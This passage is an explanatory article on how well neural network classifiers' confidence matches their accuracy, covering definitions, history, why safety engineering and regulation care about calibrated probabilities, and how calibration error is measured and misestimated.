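# Calibration of deep neural network confidence, and its use in safety and security

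## What it means for a network's confidence to be calibrated

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "pedestrian" or "empty road" for a photograph, or "malicious" or "harmless" for a file. Classifiers built on neural networks usually also give a probability that the answer is right. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 80% are correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where meteorologists were comparing forecast chances of rain with recorded rain a century ago. Calibration matters whenever a person or another program acts on the probability as well as the answer, for instance when a clinic sends a doctor the scans whose answers have a low probability.

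### From input to confidence

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable weights. For a classifier, the chain ends in one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. They can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

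Suppose a road camera's classifier has three classes (pedestrian, cyclist, empty road) and produces the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for some image. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, "pedestrian", and its confidence is that probability, 0.66.

Softmax guarantees only that its outputs are positive and sum to one, so the 0.66 in the example need not match the frequency of anything. Doubling every logit raises the confidence from 0.66 to 0.86 but leaves the answer at "pedestrian". The network could therefore have the same accuracy at many different levels of confidence, and if one of those levels is right, something in the training has to select it.

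The usual training loss does push in that direction. Cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. For the image above, the loss is 0.42 if it shows a pedestrian and 2.32 if the road was empty. The loss would be infinite if the network gave the true class a probability of zero. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

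Log loss rewards honest probabilities on average, even though the loss on a single example depends only on the probability given to the true class. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three classes. When the true class is 1, the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have the same loss. But if the true class is 1 in 80% of cases and 2 in the other 20%, the first prediction has an average loss of 0.50 and the second 0.64, and every other prediction also does worse than the first. A score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, is another.

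A network that reached the lowest possible expected cross-entropy would output the true probability of each class given the input, and would therefore be calibrated. But this guarantee applies to the expected loss over the whole population, and training uses only a finite sample.

### The definition

The definition that most work on deep networks uses comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $Y$ for the true class, $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The network is perfectly calibrated if

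$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A network is calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence $p$, the share that are correct is $p$. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. If only 65 are, the network is overconfident at that level, and if 95 are, it is underconfident. A network can be overconfident at one level and underconfident at another.

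The definition describes groups of predictions, so a single wrong answer at 80% confidence is not evidence of bad calibration. Britain's Met Office used to explain its rain forecasts this way, in a passage that Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce. A dry day after an 80% forecast did not make the forecast wrong, but over a long run of such forecasts it should rain on about 80% of the days. The probability in the definition is also taken over a particular population of inputs and labels, so calibration depends on the source of the data as well as the network. A network that is calibrated on one hospital's scans may not be calibrated on another's.

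Researchers also cannot check the equation exactly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share the same value of $p$. Instead, they group predictions with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

### The top answer, each class, and the whole vector

Guo and colleagues' definition covers only the confidence assigned to the class the network predicts. Stricter definitions are possible when there are more than two classes, and the literature has at least three versions.

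*Confidence calibration* is the definition above. It concerns the top answer alone.

*Class-wise calibration* applies the test to every class separately. Among all inputs for which the network gives class $k$ probability $s$, whether or not $k$ is the top answer, a fraction $s$ should belong to class $k$.

*Full calibration* (also called multiclass, canonical, strong or auto-calibration) concerns the whole list of probabilities at once. Among all inputs that receive the list (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), 70% should belong to the first class, 10% to the second and 20% to the third.

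Full calibration implies the other two, but neither of them implies full calibration. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster always assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three classes that occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Its top answer has a confidence of 0.4 and is right 40% of the time, so the forecaster is confidence-calibrated. But the second class is actually the most likely, and the forecaster gives the third class three times its true probability.

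Class-wise calibration would detect that case but misses others. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) gives an example with two different forecasts that both put the chance of rain at 0.3. It rains 20% of the time after one and 40% of the time after the other. If the two forecasts are equally common, it rains 30% of the time on average, so the rain probability counts as calibrated even though it is wrong for each forecast.

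When there are only two classes, the class-wise and full versions of calibration are equivalent, but confidence calibration as defined here is not quite equivalent to them, although Silva Filho and colleagues describe all three as equivalent. For example, a malware detector might label half of all files "malicious" and half "harmless", always with a confidence of 0.8. If 90% of the "malicious" labels and 70% of the "harmless" ones are correct, then 80% of all its labels are correct and the detector is confidence-calibrated, yet 30% of the files it labels harmless are malware. Missing malware and flagging a harmless file are unlikely to be equally harmful to someone who runs the detector.

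Weaker forms of calibration are used mainly because full calibration is close to impossible to test. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of labelled examples needed to tell a fully calibrated classifier from one that is far from it grows exponentially with the number of classes, and image classifiers commonly have a hundred or a thousand classes. Confidence calibration needs only one comparison of confidence with accuracy, however many classes there are, and it has become the most common form. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that in safety-critical uses the right action may depend on the probability of an unlikely but severe outcome, which confidence calibration does not check because it covers only the top answer. For example, when a classifier is 90% confident that a road is empty, confidence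 calibration does not test how it divides the other 10% between a plastic bag and a child.

The terminology is inconsistent. Guo and colleagues called their version simply "perfect calibration", and Resin and colleagues found two different definitions each for "top-label calibration" and "marginal calibration". An unqualified statement that a deep network "is calibrated" usually refers to the top answer.

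### Calibration, accuracy and refinement

A network that is right 60% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.6 is calibrated. One that is right 95% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 is more accurate but overconfident. Accuracy and calibration are therefore separate properties. A third property, refinement, is how well the scores separate cases with different outcomes, whatever the scale of the scores.

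In the standard example, a forecaster knows only the long-run frequency of rain and announces it every day. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) calls this forecaster well calibrated but "clearly useless". The paper orders calibrated forecasters by how refined they are. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if randomly blurring A's forecasts could produce forecasts that behave like B's. The constant forecaster is the least refined, and a forecaster who announces only 0 or 1 and is always right is the most refined. Many pairs in between cannot be ranked, because neither forecaster's predictions are a blurred version of the other's.

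An invented example with numbers shows how differently the two properties behave. Let 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease.

- Model A gives every patient a 0.1 probability of being ill. Its top answer is "healthy" every time, with a confidence of 0.9, and it is right 90% of the time. Its calibration is perfect by all three definitions, and it finds none of the sick.
- Model B gives every sick patient 0.6 and every healthy one 0.4. It ranks the patients perfectly and its top answer is always right, but its probabilities are badly wrong: of the patients given 0.6, all are ill.

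On the Brier score, computed on the probability of illness, A gets 0.09 and B gets 0.16. Lower is better, so the useless model wins. The reason becomes visible once the score is split in two. For each score $s$ that a model gives out, let $c$ be the share of cases with that score that turn out positive. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\text{average of } (s - c)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } c(1 - c)}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

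All of A's 0.09 is refinement error and all of B's 0.16 is calibration error. The meteorologist Frederick Sanders introduced this split for the Brier score in 1963, and DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every strictly proper scoring rule divides in the same way. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a network's cross-entropy loss also combines refinement error and calibration error.

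The two errors differ in whether remapping a model's outputs afterwards can correct them. Anyone with some labelled data can correct model B by replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0, which brings its Brier score to zero. But no replacement for model A's single output of 0.1 can separate the sick patients from the healthy ones. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) states this generally: the calibration error is exactly how much the best possible remapping of a model's outputs would reduce its loss, and the refinement error is the loss that remains. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is useful, and poor calibration may be easy to fix.

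### From rain forecasts to deep networks

In 1920 the American forecaster Cleve Hallenbeck published a table that grouped 123 of his rain forecasts by stated probability and gave the share of each group that was followed by rain. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, and the stated probabilities in most of the other groups were also slightly too low. Researchers use the same method to check the confidence of neural networks.

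*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to hedge, that is, to shape their forecasts to suit the scoring system instead of the weather. In his example, ten forecasts, three of them followed by rain, scored 0.19 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). A forecaster with no skill who gave a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. Brier also saw that agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies was not enough to show that forecasts were useful. Judging usefulness also required knowing how often the forecast probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

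The statistician David Cox supplied a formal test in 1958. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and fits a line that predicts the log-odds of the real outcome from the log-odds of the forecast:

$$\text{log-odds(outcome)} = a + b \times \text{log-odds(forecast)}$$

Perfect calibration requires $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The slope $b$ shows whether the forecasts are too extreme or not extreme enough. With $a = 0$ and a slope of 0.5, for example, events forecast at 90% happen only 75% of the time. Cox wrote that probabilities with a slope below 1 "vary too much", while those with a slope above 1 "do not vary enough" (quoted in Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). The intercept $a$, with the slope held at 1, measures general bias. A positive value means the model underestimates risk on average, and a negative value means it overestimates risk (*Towards reliable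 predictive analytics*, 2023). Medical researchers still use the test widely. Mattei and Loureiro regard Cox's slope as the first appearance of temperature scaling, now the most popular correction for neural networks.

Machine learning researchers came to the problem of calibration through support vector machines, which don't produce probabilities. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary and outputs a signed distance from it. Platt (1999) converted this distance into a probability by fitting an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters, without changing the trained machine. Fitting a small correction on top of a trained classifier has been the usual approach ever since.

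According to Guo and colleagues, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found in 2005 that the neural networks of the day typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues showed that newer networks could be poorly calibrated. They trained LeNet, a 5-layer network of a 1990s design, and a 110-layer ResNet, then a recent design, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The move from two classes to many cannot by itself explain this difference, because both networks faced the same 100-class task.

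For years afterwards, papers on calibration usually opened with the claim that modern networks are overconfident. That claim describes the networks of 2017, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found several newer image models underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs.

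## Why safety and security work asks for calibrated confidence

Guo and colleagues measured calibration because other parts of a system often act on a network's confidence. They wrote that if a self-driving car's camera network gives no confident answer about an obstruction ahead, the car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. If a diagnosis network has low confidence, a doctor should take over. Both safeguards can fail when a network is overconfident, because its confidence stays too high to trigger them.

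In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda for the field, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) describe the same need in terms of supervision. The people who monitor a system have to know "when to trust a deployed ML system or when to override it". Otherwise, they may defer to the system too much and give up control they should have kept.

Reviews of safety engineering came to calibration through certification and runtime monitoring. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, surveyed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020, with an emphasis on transport, and found that no method yet existed for certifying such systems. They called it "crucial" that uncertainty estimates in safety-critical systems be calibrated. They also wanted confidence to be high for correct answers and low for wrong ones, a property called refinement.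 Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, started from engineering standards that recommend monitoring a system while it runs. A monitor for ordinary software checks a set of rules to detect crashes and hardware faults. A neural network's wrong answer breaks no such rule, so the obvious signal to monitor is the network's own probability. Mohseni and colleagues warned that this probability does not fully represent the network's uncertainty and so cannot guarantee that a monitor will predict failures.

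Valdenegro-Toro (2021) made the most sweeping demand in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, writing that all applications of computer vision "should use only methods producing calibrated epistemic uncertainty". Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's own lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. He listed 16 applications, from pedestrian tracking to detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and found that 15 had no method for estimating uncertainty. The list is small, hand-picked and several years old, so it is better evidence of what researchers neglected in 2021 than of current practice.

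In *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) argue that overconfidence is much worse than underconfidence. Their example is a classifier that decides whether it is safe for a plane to land. They propose a score for "safe" calibration that penalizes overconfidence more heavily. If the classifier gives a 0.99 probability that landing is safe when it is not, the score is about 4.5. If it gives only 0.6 when landing is safe, the score is about −0.16. Zero is the ideal, but a classifier that always answers 0.5 also scores exactly zero, even though it would not help a pilot decide whether to land.

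These arguments rest mostly on hypothetical cases. For example, Salamon, Salamon and colleagues (2022) state in *Estimating Classification Confidence Using Kernel Densities* that miscalibration can cause catastrophic errors, especially in medical and military decisions, but they describe no such error. Valdenegro-Toro cites real accidents with experimental self-driving vehicles, which he attributes to situations missing from the training data. These accidents are more direct evidence of the need to recognise unfamiliar inputs than of the need for calibration.

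### What the law and the risk frameworks require

The European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which it defines through existing product-safety law and a list of sensitive uses. *Article 15* requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and requires their instructions for use to state that level and the metrics used to measure it. *Article 13* requires the instructions to include, where applicable, information that helps the organisation using the system interpret its output. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it.

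None of the three articles mentions calibration, confidence or uncertainty, so the Act at most implies a duty to calibrate. The best argument for such a duty probably rests on Article 14. A radiologist who sees "97%" beside a finding can hardly interpret it correctly if such findings are right only 80% of the time. But a provider could perhaps comply with Article 14 without calibrating, by hiding the number or warning users that it is not a probability.

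The Act does not define accuracy either, as Schnurr (2025) points out in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*. When the Commission asked for technical standards in 2023, it took accuracy to mean a system's ability to do the task it was designed for. That definition can include calibration whenever the task is to supply a probability. Schnurr's proposal is narrower and would set the minimum at the average accuracy of people doing the same task, or of a better non-AI system if one is in common use. A badly overconfident network could pass that test because it measures only accuracy.

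The details may come from a standard. Schnurr explains that the law presumes a system compliant if it conforms to the official European standards. One on accuracy, EN 18229-4, is in preparation. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes the draft as terms, requirements and guidance for every sector. The entry of the same name from DIN, the German standards institute, gives August 2026 as the start of the project. There is still time to write the standard, since the duties for the listed sensitive uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to *What the EU AI Act Article 14 Demands of Human AI Systems* by the software company ServisBOT.

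In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) recommends accuracy measures such as false positive and false negative rates, on test data that represent the expected conditions of use, but sets no calibration requirement. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) comes closer to one. It calls for organisations to document a system's "knowledge limits" and to show that the system can fail safely when it operates beyond them. It also calls for "measures of uncertainty", but these describe how precisely a tester knows the error rate, so a system could meet this provision without attaching a probability to any individual answer.

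### Acting on a probability

The case for calibration is clearest when a program has to choose between two mistakes with different costs. Suppose a car must decide whether to brake, and let $p$ be the probability that a pedestrian is ahead. A needless stop costs 1 unit, driving on when someone is there costs 99, and the right choice costs nothing. The expected cost of driving on is $99p$ and the expected cost of braking is $1-p$, so braking is cheaper when

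$$99p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.01.$$

In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. The numbers here are invented, but the threshold will be close to zero whenever a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

Now suppose the network outputs a pedestrian probability of 0.005 for a group of images in which the true rate is 0.02. Because 0.005 is below the threshold of 0.01, the car drives on, with an expected loss of 99 × 0.02 = 1.98 per image. Braking would have had an expected loss of 0.98. The network's confidence that the road is empty is 99.5%, but it is right 98% of the time, so a gap of 1.5 percentage points roughly doubles the expected loss. The gap is also hard to detect, because 100 such images would contain two pedestrians on average and would contain none about 13% of the time.

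Much larger errors can be harmless. If the network reported 0.30 for the same images, the car would brake, which is the right decision. Miscalibration changes a decision only when the reported probability and the true one fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A network's average calibration does not measure how often that happens.

By the same arithmetic, the underconfidence that Sumler and colleagues prefer is safe only where holding back is safe. Consider an intrusion detector that can cut a hospital off from the internet. If a needless disconnection does 9 units of harm and a missed intrusion does 1, the detector should disconnect the hospital only when the probability of an intrusion is above 0.9. Suppose it reports 0.85 when the true probability is 0.95. It leaves the connection open, and the expected harm is 0.95 instead of the 0.45 expected from disconnecting.

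If the costs are fixed, an engineer doesn't need calibrated probabilities. She can try many thresholds on labelled data and keep whichever gives the lowest total cost, even if the scores are on an arbitrary scale. But she would have to search again for every new set of costs, whereas with calibrated probabilities the car can recompute the threshold on the spot. For example, if a lorry close behind the car raises the cost of a needless stop from 1 to 11, the right threshold moves from 0.01 to 0.10.

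Calibration also matters when a system combines several sources, as Guo and colleagues mention for speech recognition and object detection. Suppose pedestrians appear in 1% of situations, and a camera and a radar each independently put the probability at 0.10. Each raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. Applying both factors gives odds of about 1.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.55. If the camera's network is overconfident and doubles its log-odds, it reports 0.012 instead of 0.10, and the combined probability falls to 0.12. The combined estimate then indicates that the road is probably empty, even though the network still ranks the camera's images in the same order.

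### Passing cases on

In Guo and colleagues' medical example, the network either answers or passes the case to a doctor, which is called selective prediction. Two numbers describe how well this works: coverage, the share of cases the network answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering raises coverage and usually raises risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

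Suppose a model classifies ten scans with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, and gets the fifth, eighth and ninth wrong. The table shows four points on the model's curve. The third column shows how squaring every confidence changes the threshold.

| Coverage | Lowest confidence answered | The same, squared | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 0% |
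| 60% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1 | 17% |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 2 | 25% |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 3 | 30% |

Squaring the scores changes their calibration but not the curve of risk against coverage. The same holds for any strictly increasing function $g$, because a case with score $s$ passes the threshold $\tau$ exactly when $g(s)$ passes the threshold $g(\tau)$. Every group of answered cases therefore reappears at a new threshold, with the same coverage and risk. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it reflects refinement. A calibrated model that gives every scan a confidence of 0.9 provides no useful order, so whichever half of the scans goes to the doctor, the model will be wrong on about 10% of the rest.

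Tambon and colleagues describe two related measures. The remaining error rate is the share of all cases that get a confident wrong answer, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share that get a confident right answer. In the table's second row they are 10% and 50%. Their sum is the coverage, and the remaining error rate divided by the coverage is the risk.

Calibration matters again when someone has to choose a point on the curve in advance. A clinic that has the model answer only at a confidence of 0.80 or above gets six answers from the original scores but only four from the squared ones. Costs can again determine the threshold. If a doctor's reading costs a twentieth as much as a wrong answer, and the doctor is always right, the model should hand over to the doctor every case with a confidence below 0.95. If the doctor is wrong on 10% of these cases, the threshold drops to 0.85, because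 handing them over prevents fewer errors. Choosing the threshold well therefore requires knowing how often the doctor is wrong on the cases where the model has low confidence, which may be more often than usual.

### How people use a confidence score

Hendrycks and colleagues had human monitors in mind, and people do not compare a number with a threshold as a program does. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked online participants to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed it more when the confidence was high and less when it was low, which is how calibration is meant to help. But their decisions were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggested that distrusting the model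 in the right places leads to better answers only if the person knows something the model doesn't.

In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that badly calibrated confidence led people to misjudge when to rely on an AI and made their decisions worse. People also had difficulty noticing the miscalibration. In a second experiment, telling participants how well calibrated the AI was helped them spot miscalibration, but they then trusted the AI too little, and their decisions did not improve.

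Some evidence also counts against showing people calibrated numbers. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) used records of how people respond to AI advice to choose how to distort a model's confidence. On four tasks with images, text and tables, making the AI look more confident than it should have been improved people's final answers. A likely reason is that people give good advice too little weight. However, the distortion is fitted to the habits of particular users, and it would mislead a program or a trained operator that treated the number as the actual probability of being correct.

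More recent work compares the model's confidence with the user's. In a 2025 study, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, 703 people played an online card game with an AI assistant. They did better when the AI's confidence was better aligned with their own. Alignment here roughly means that an outcome was more likely whenever either the AI or the player was more confident of it. Calibrating the AI's confidence separately at each level of the player's confidence improved both alignment and results. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee alignment, because it averages over everyone who sees a given score. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves drifted towards the confidence the AI displayed, and that this effect could last after the AI was gone. A person monitoring an AI system who is affected in this way is a less independent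 check on it.

All of these experiments had modest stakes, unlike decisions in a cockpit or a hospital ward. They provide fair evidence that miscalibrated confidence misleads people, and weaker evidence that calibrated confidence is enough to improve their decisions.

### What has to hold in use

A threshold computed from costs is right only if the probabilities are still calibrated when the system is running. Hendrycks and colleagues called calibration on data unlike the training data "the greater challenge", and a monitor most needs a warning on such data. A network that has passed every test on familiar images may still be confidently wrong on its first images of snow.

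The model's confidence scores must also separate likely errors from other answers, and in a busy institution this can matter more than calibration. Suppose a clinic's model marks 150 of the day's 1,000 scans as too uncertain, but the doctors have time for only 50. The clinic should send them the 50 scans with the lowest confidence, a choice that depends on the order of the scores and not on the cost-based threshold. Passing on all 150 is also risky. Hendrycks and colleagues, discussing detectors of unusual inputs, warn that too many false alarms tire operators until they stop responding.

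Finally, a person or an automatic system has to act on a low score. Only one application on Valdenegro-Toro's list had a way to estimate uncertainty, a breast cancer detector built from three networks. Its developers combined the networks to improve performance and did not use disagreement among them to warn the physician. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second, which may leave no time for a person to respond, so its fallback has to be automatic. The fallback also has to work in the conditions that produced the low score. If the car falls back on a second sensor that fog degrades as badly as the camera, it will see no better, even if the warning from the camera's network was well calibrated.

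## How calibration is measured

To check calibration, researchers group predictions with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the results. The expected calibration error (ECE), which most papers report, is the weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Both are easy to compute, but the ECE can be far too low or far too high, depending on the bins and the amount of data.

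### From predictions to a reliability diagram

The usual procedure, which Guo and colleagues set out, needs $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training. For each one, the tester records the confidence $\hat{p}$ and whether the answer was right. She then cuts the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width, most often 15, and computes two averages for each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{acc}(B_m) = \frac{\text{number of correct answers in } B_m}{|B_m|}, \qquad \text{conf}(B_m) = \frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i \in B_m} \hat{p}_i$$

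Suppose a network makes only ten predictions, six with a confidence of 0.95 and four with a confidence of 0.65. With ten bins of width 0.1, eight bins stay empty and two are filled:

| Bin | Predictions | Correct | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 4 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10, underconfident |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 6 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28, overconfident |

On the reliability diagram, the point for the predictions at 0.65 lies above the diagonal, and the point for those at 0.95 lies below it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* recommends placing each point at the bin's average confidence, because the bin's centre can be misleading when the predictions are near one edge. It also adds error bars. In the example, the standard errors of the two accuracies are about 0.22 and 0.19, so the gap at 0.65 is well within sampling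 noise and the gap at 0.95 is only one and a half standard errors.

A reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. A large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only three images out of 10,000, so Guo and colleagues printed a histogram of the confidences above each diagram.

### Expected and maximum calibration error

The ECE weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

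$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the ten predictions this is 0.6 × 0.283 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21. On average, the network's confidence is 21 percentage points away from its accuracy.

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.28. Guo and colleagues suggested it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. Its weakness is that it depends on a single bin, often one with very few predictions.

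Some papers square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives 0.23 in the example. This version gives large gaps more weight. Papers use "calibration error" for both versions, so readers have to check the formula before comparing numbers across papers.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

If the tester had put all ten predictions into one bin, the average confidence would have been 0.83 and the accuracy 0.70. The ECE would have fallen from 0.21 to 0.13 without any change to the network, because the overconfident predictions contribute +0.17 and the underconfident ones −0.04, and these partly cancel within a single bin.

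Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true error. However, for any choice of bins, they constructed a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In each bin, the model's probability is too high half the time and too low the other half, so the errors cancel.

Kumar and colleagues also found the effect in a real network. They corrected the confidence of VGG16, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, with Platt's method and measured its calibration error on 25,000 ImageNet photographs. The error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but it was at least twice that with finer bins. Two earlier studies, cited in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022), found that the number of bins can even change which of two networks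 appears better calibrated.

### Too few predictions

Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer predictions in each bin, which raises the ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.8. On average eight will be right, but seven or nine are also likely, and a gap between accuracy and confidence in either direction adds to the ECE. The expected gap from chance alone is about 0.10 with ten predictions and about 0.01 with 1,000. A perfectly calibrated network therefore nearly always has an ECE above zero.

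In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with the same distribution of confidences as a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Across a million samples of 200 predictions each, the standard ECE with 15 equal-width bins consistently showed a large calibration error, even though the true error was zero. Because noise pushes the ECE up and cancellation pushes it down, the best number of bins increases with the sample size.

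In a further simulation, Roelofs and colleagues estimated how many predictions a tester needs to detect miscalibration while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time. Detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, the tester could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Many medical and security test sets are about that size, so a small ECE on one of them is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated.

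The simplest remedy is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. Accurate networks give most answers a confidence close to 1, so equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin and few in each of the others. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins reduced the bias of every binned estimator they tried. They also proposed increasing the number of bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next.

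Meteorologists had already devised another remedy, which subtracts the error that chance would be expected to produce. For squared gaps, with $n_m$ predictions in bin $m$, the debiased estimate is

$$\sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\left[\bigl(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1 - \text{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

In the ten-prediction example, the sum is 0.0522 without the subtraction and 0.0005 with it, so chance could account for almost all of the apparent error. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins without the subtraction, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of bins with it. Roelofs and colleagues found that the debiased estimate was more accurate than their own rule when models were perfectly calibrated, but less accurate when models had realistic errors.

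A tester can also estimate how often a calibrated network would have an ECE at least as high as the one she measured. She keeps the recorded confidences, randomly marks each answer right or wrong using its confidence as the probability of being right, computes the ECE, and repeats this many times. For the ten predictions, a calibrated network would have an ECE of 0.12 on average and would reach 0.21 or more about 11% of the time, so the measured 0.21 is weak evidence of miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* warns that every real classifier will fail such a test given enough data, so the size of the error matters as well as the test result.

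### Distance from calibration

The ECE can also change sharply when a model's outputs barely change, and more data would not fix this. Błasiok and colleagues describe two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A model that outputs a probability of 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If the outputs change to 0.499 for the first input and 0.501 for the second, the ECE jumps to 0.499.

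When predictions are grouped into bins, the measured calibration error depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. Suppose a binary classifier scores half its inputs just below 0.5 and the other half just above it by the same amount, and the first half are all negative and the second half all positive. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both scores fall into the middle bin and the measured error is zero. With an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the error is about one half. The example is artificial, but deep networks give almost every input a slightly different score, so their measured error can also depend on where the bin boundaries fall.

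Błasiok and colleagues proposed a different quantity as the ground truth. The distance from calibration of a model $f$ is the smallest average change in its outputs that would make it perfectly calibrated:

$$\text{dCE}(f) = \min_{g \text{ calibrated}} \; \mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - g(x)|$$

In the example the distance is 0.001, because moving both outputs to 0.5 calibrates the model. Which figure is better depends on how the outputs will be used. An engineer who plans to remap them can replace 0.499 with 0 and 0.501 with 1 and get a perfect model, so the ECE of 0.499 correctly indicates how much she could gain. The distance of 0.001 is better for someone who will use the outputs as they are, since the model is practically the same as the calibrated one that always outputs 0.5.

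*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact method very probably does not exist, although efficient approximations do. Błasiok and colleagues proved that a tester who sees only outputs and labels, not inputs, may be unable to tell a distance from its square. Roughly speaking, distances of 0.1 and 0.01 may look identical.

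They identified three measures that come as close as this limit allows or nearly so. One adds the width of the bins to the binned ECE, which turns it into an upper limit on the distance. The price is high: with 15 equal-width bins, an ECE of 0.02 guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.087. Another, the smooth calibration error, uses no bins:

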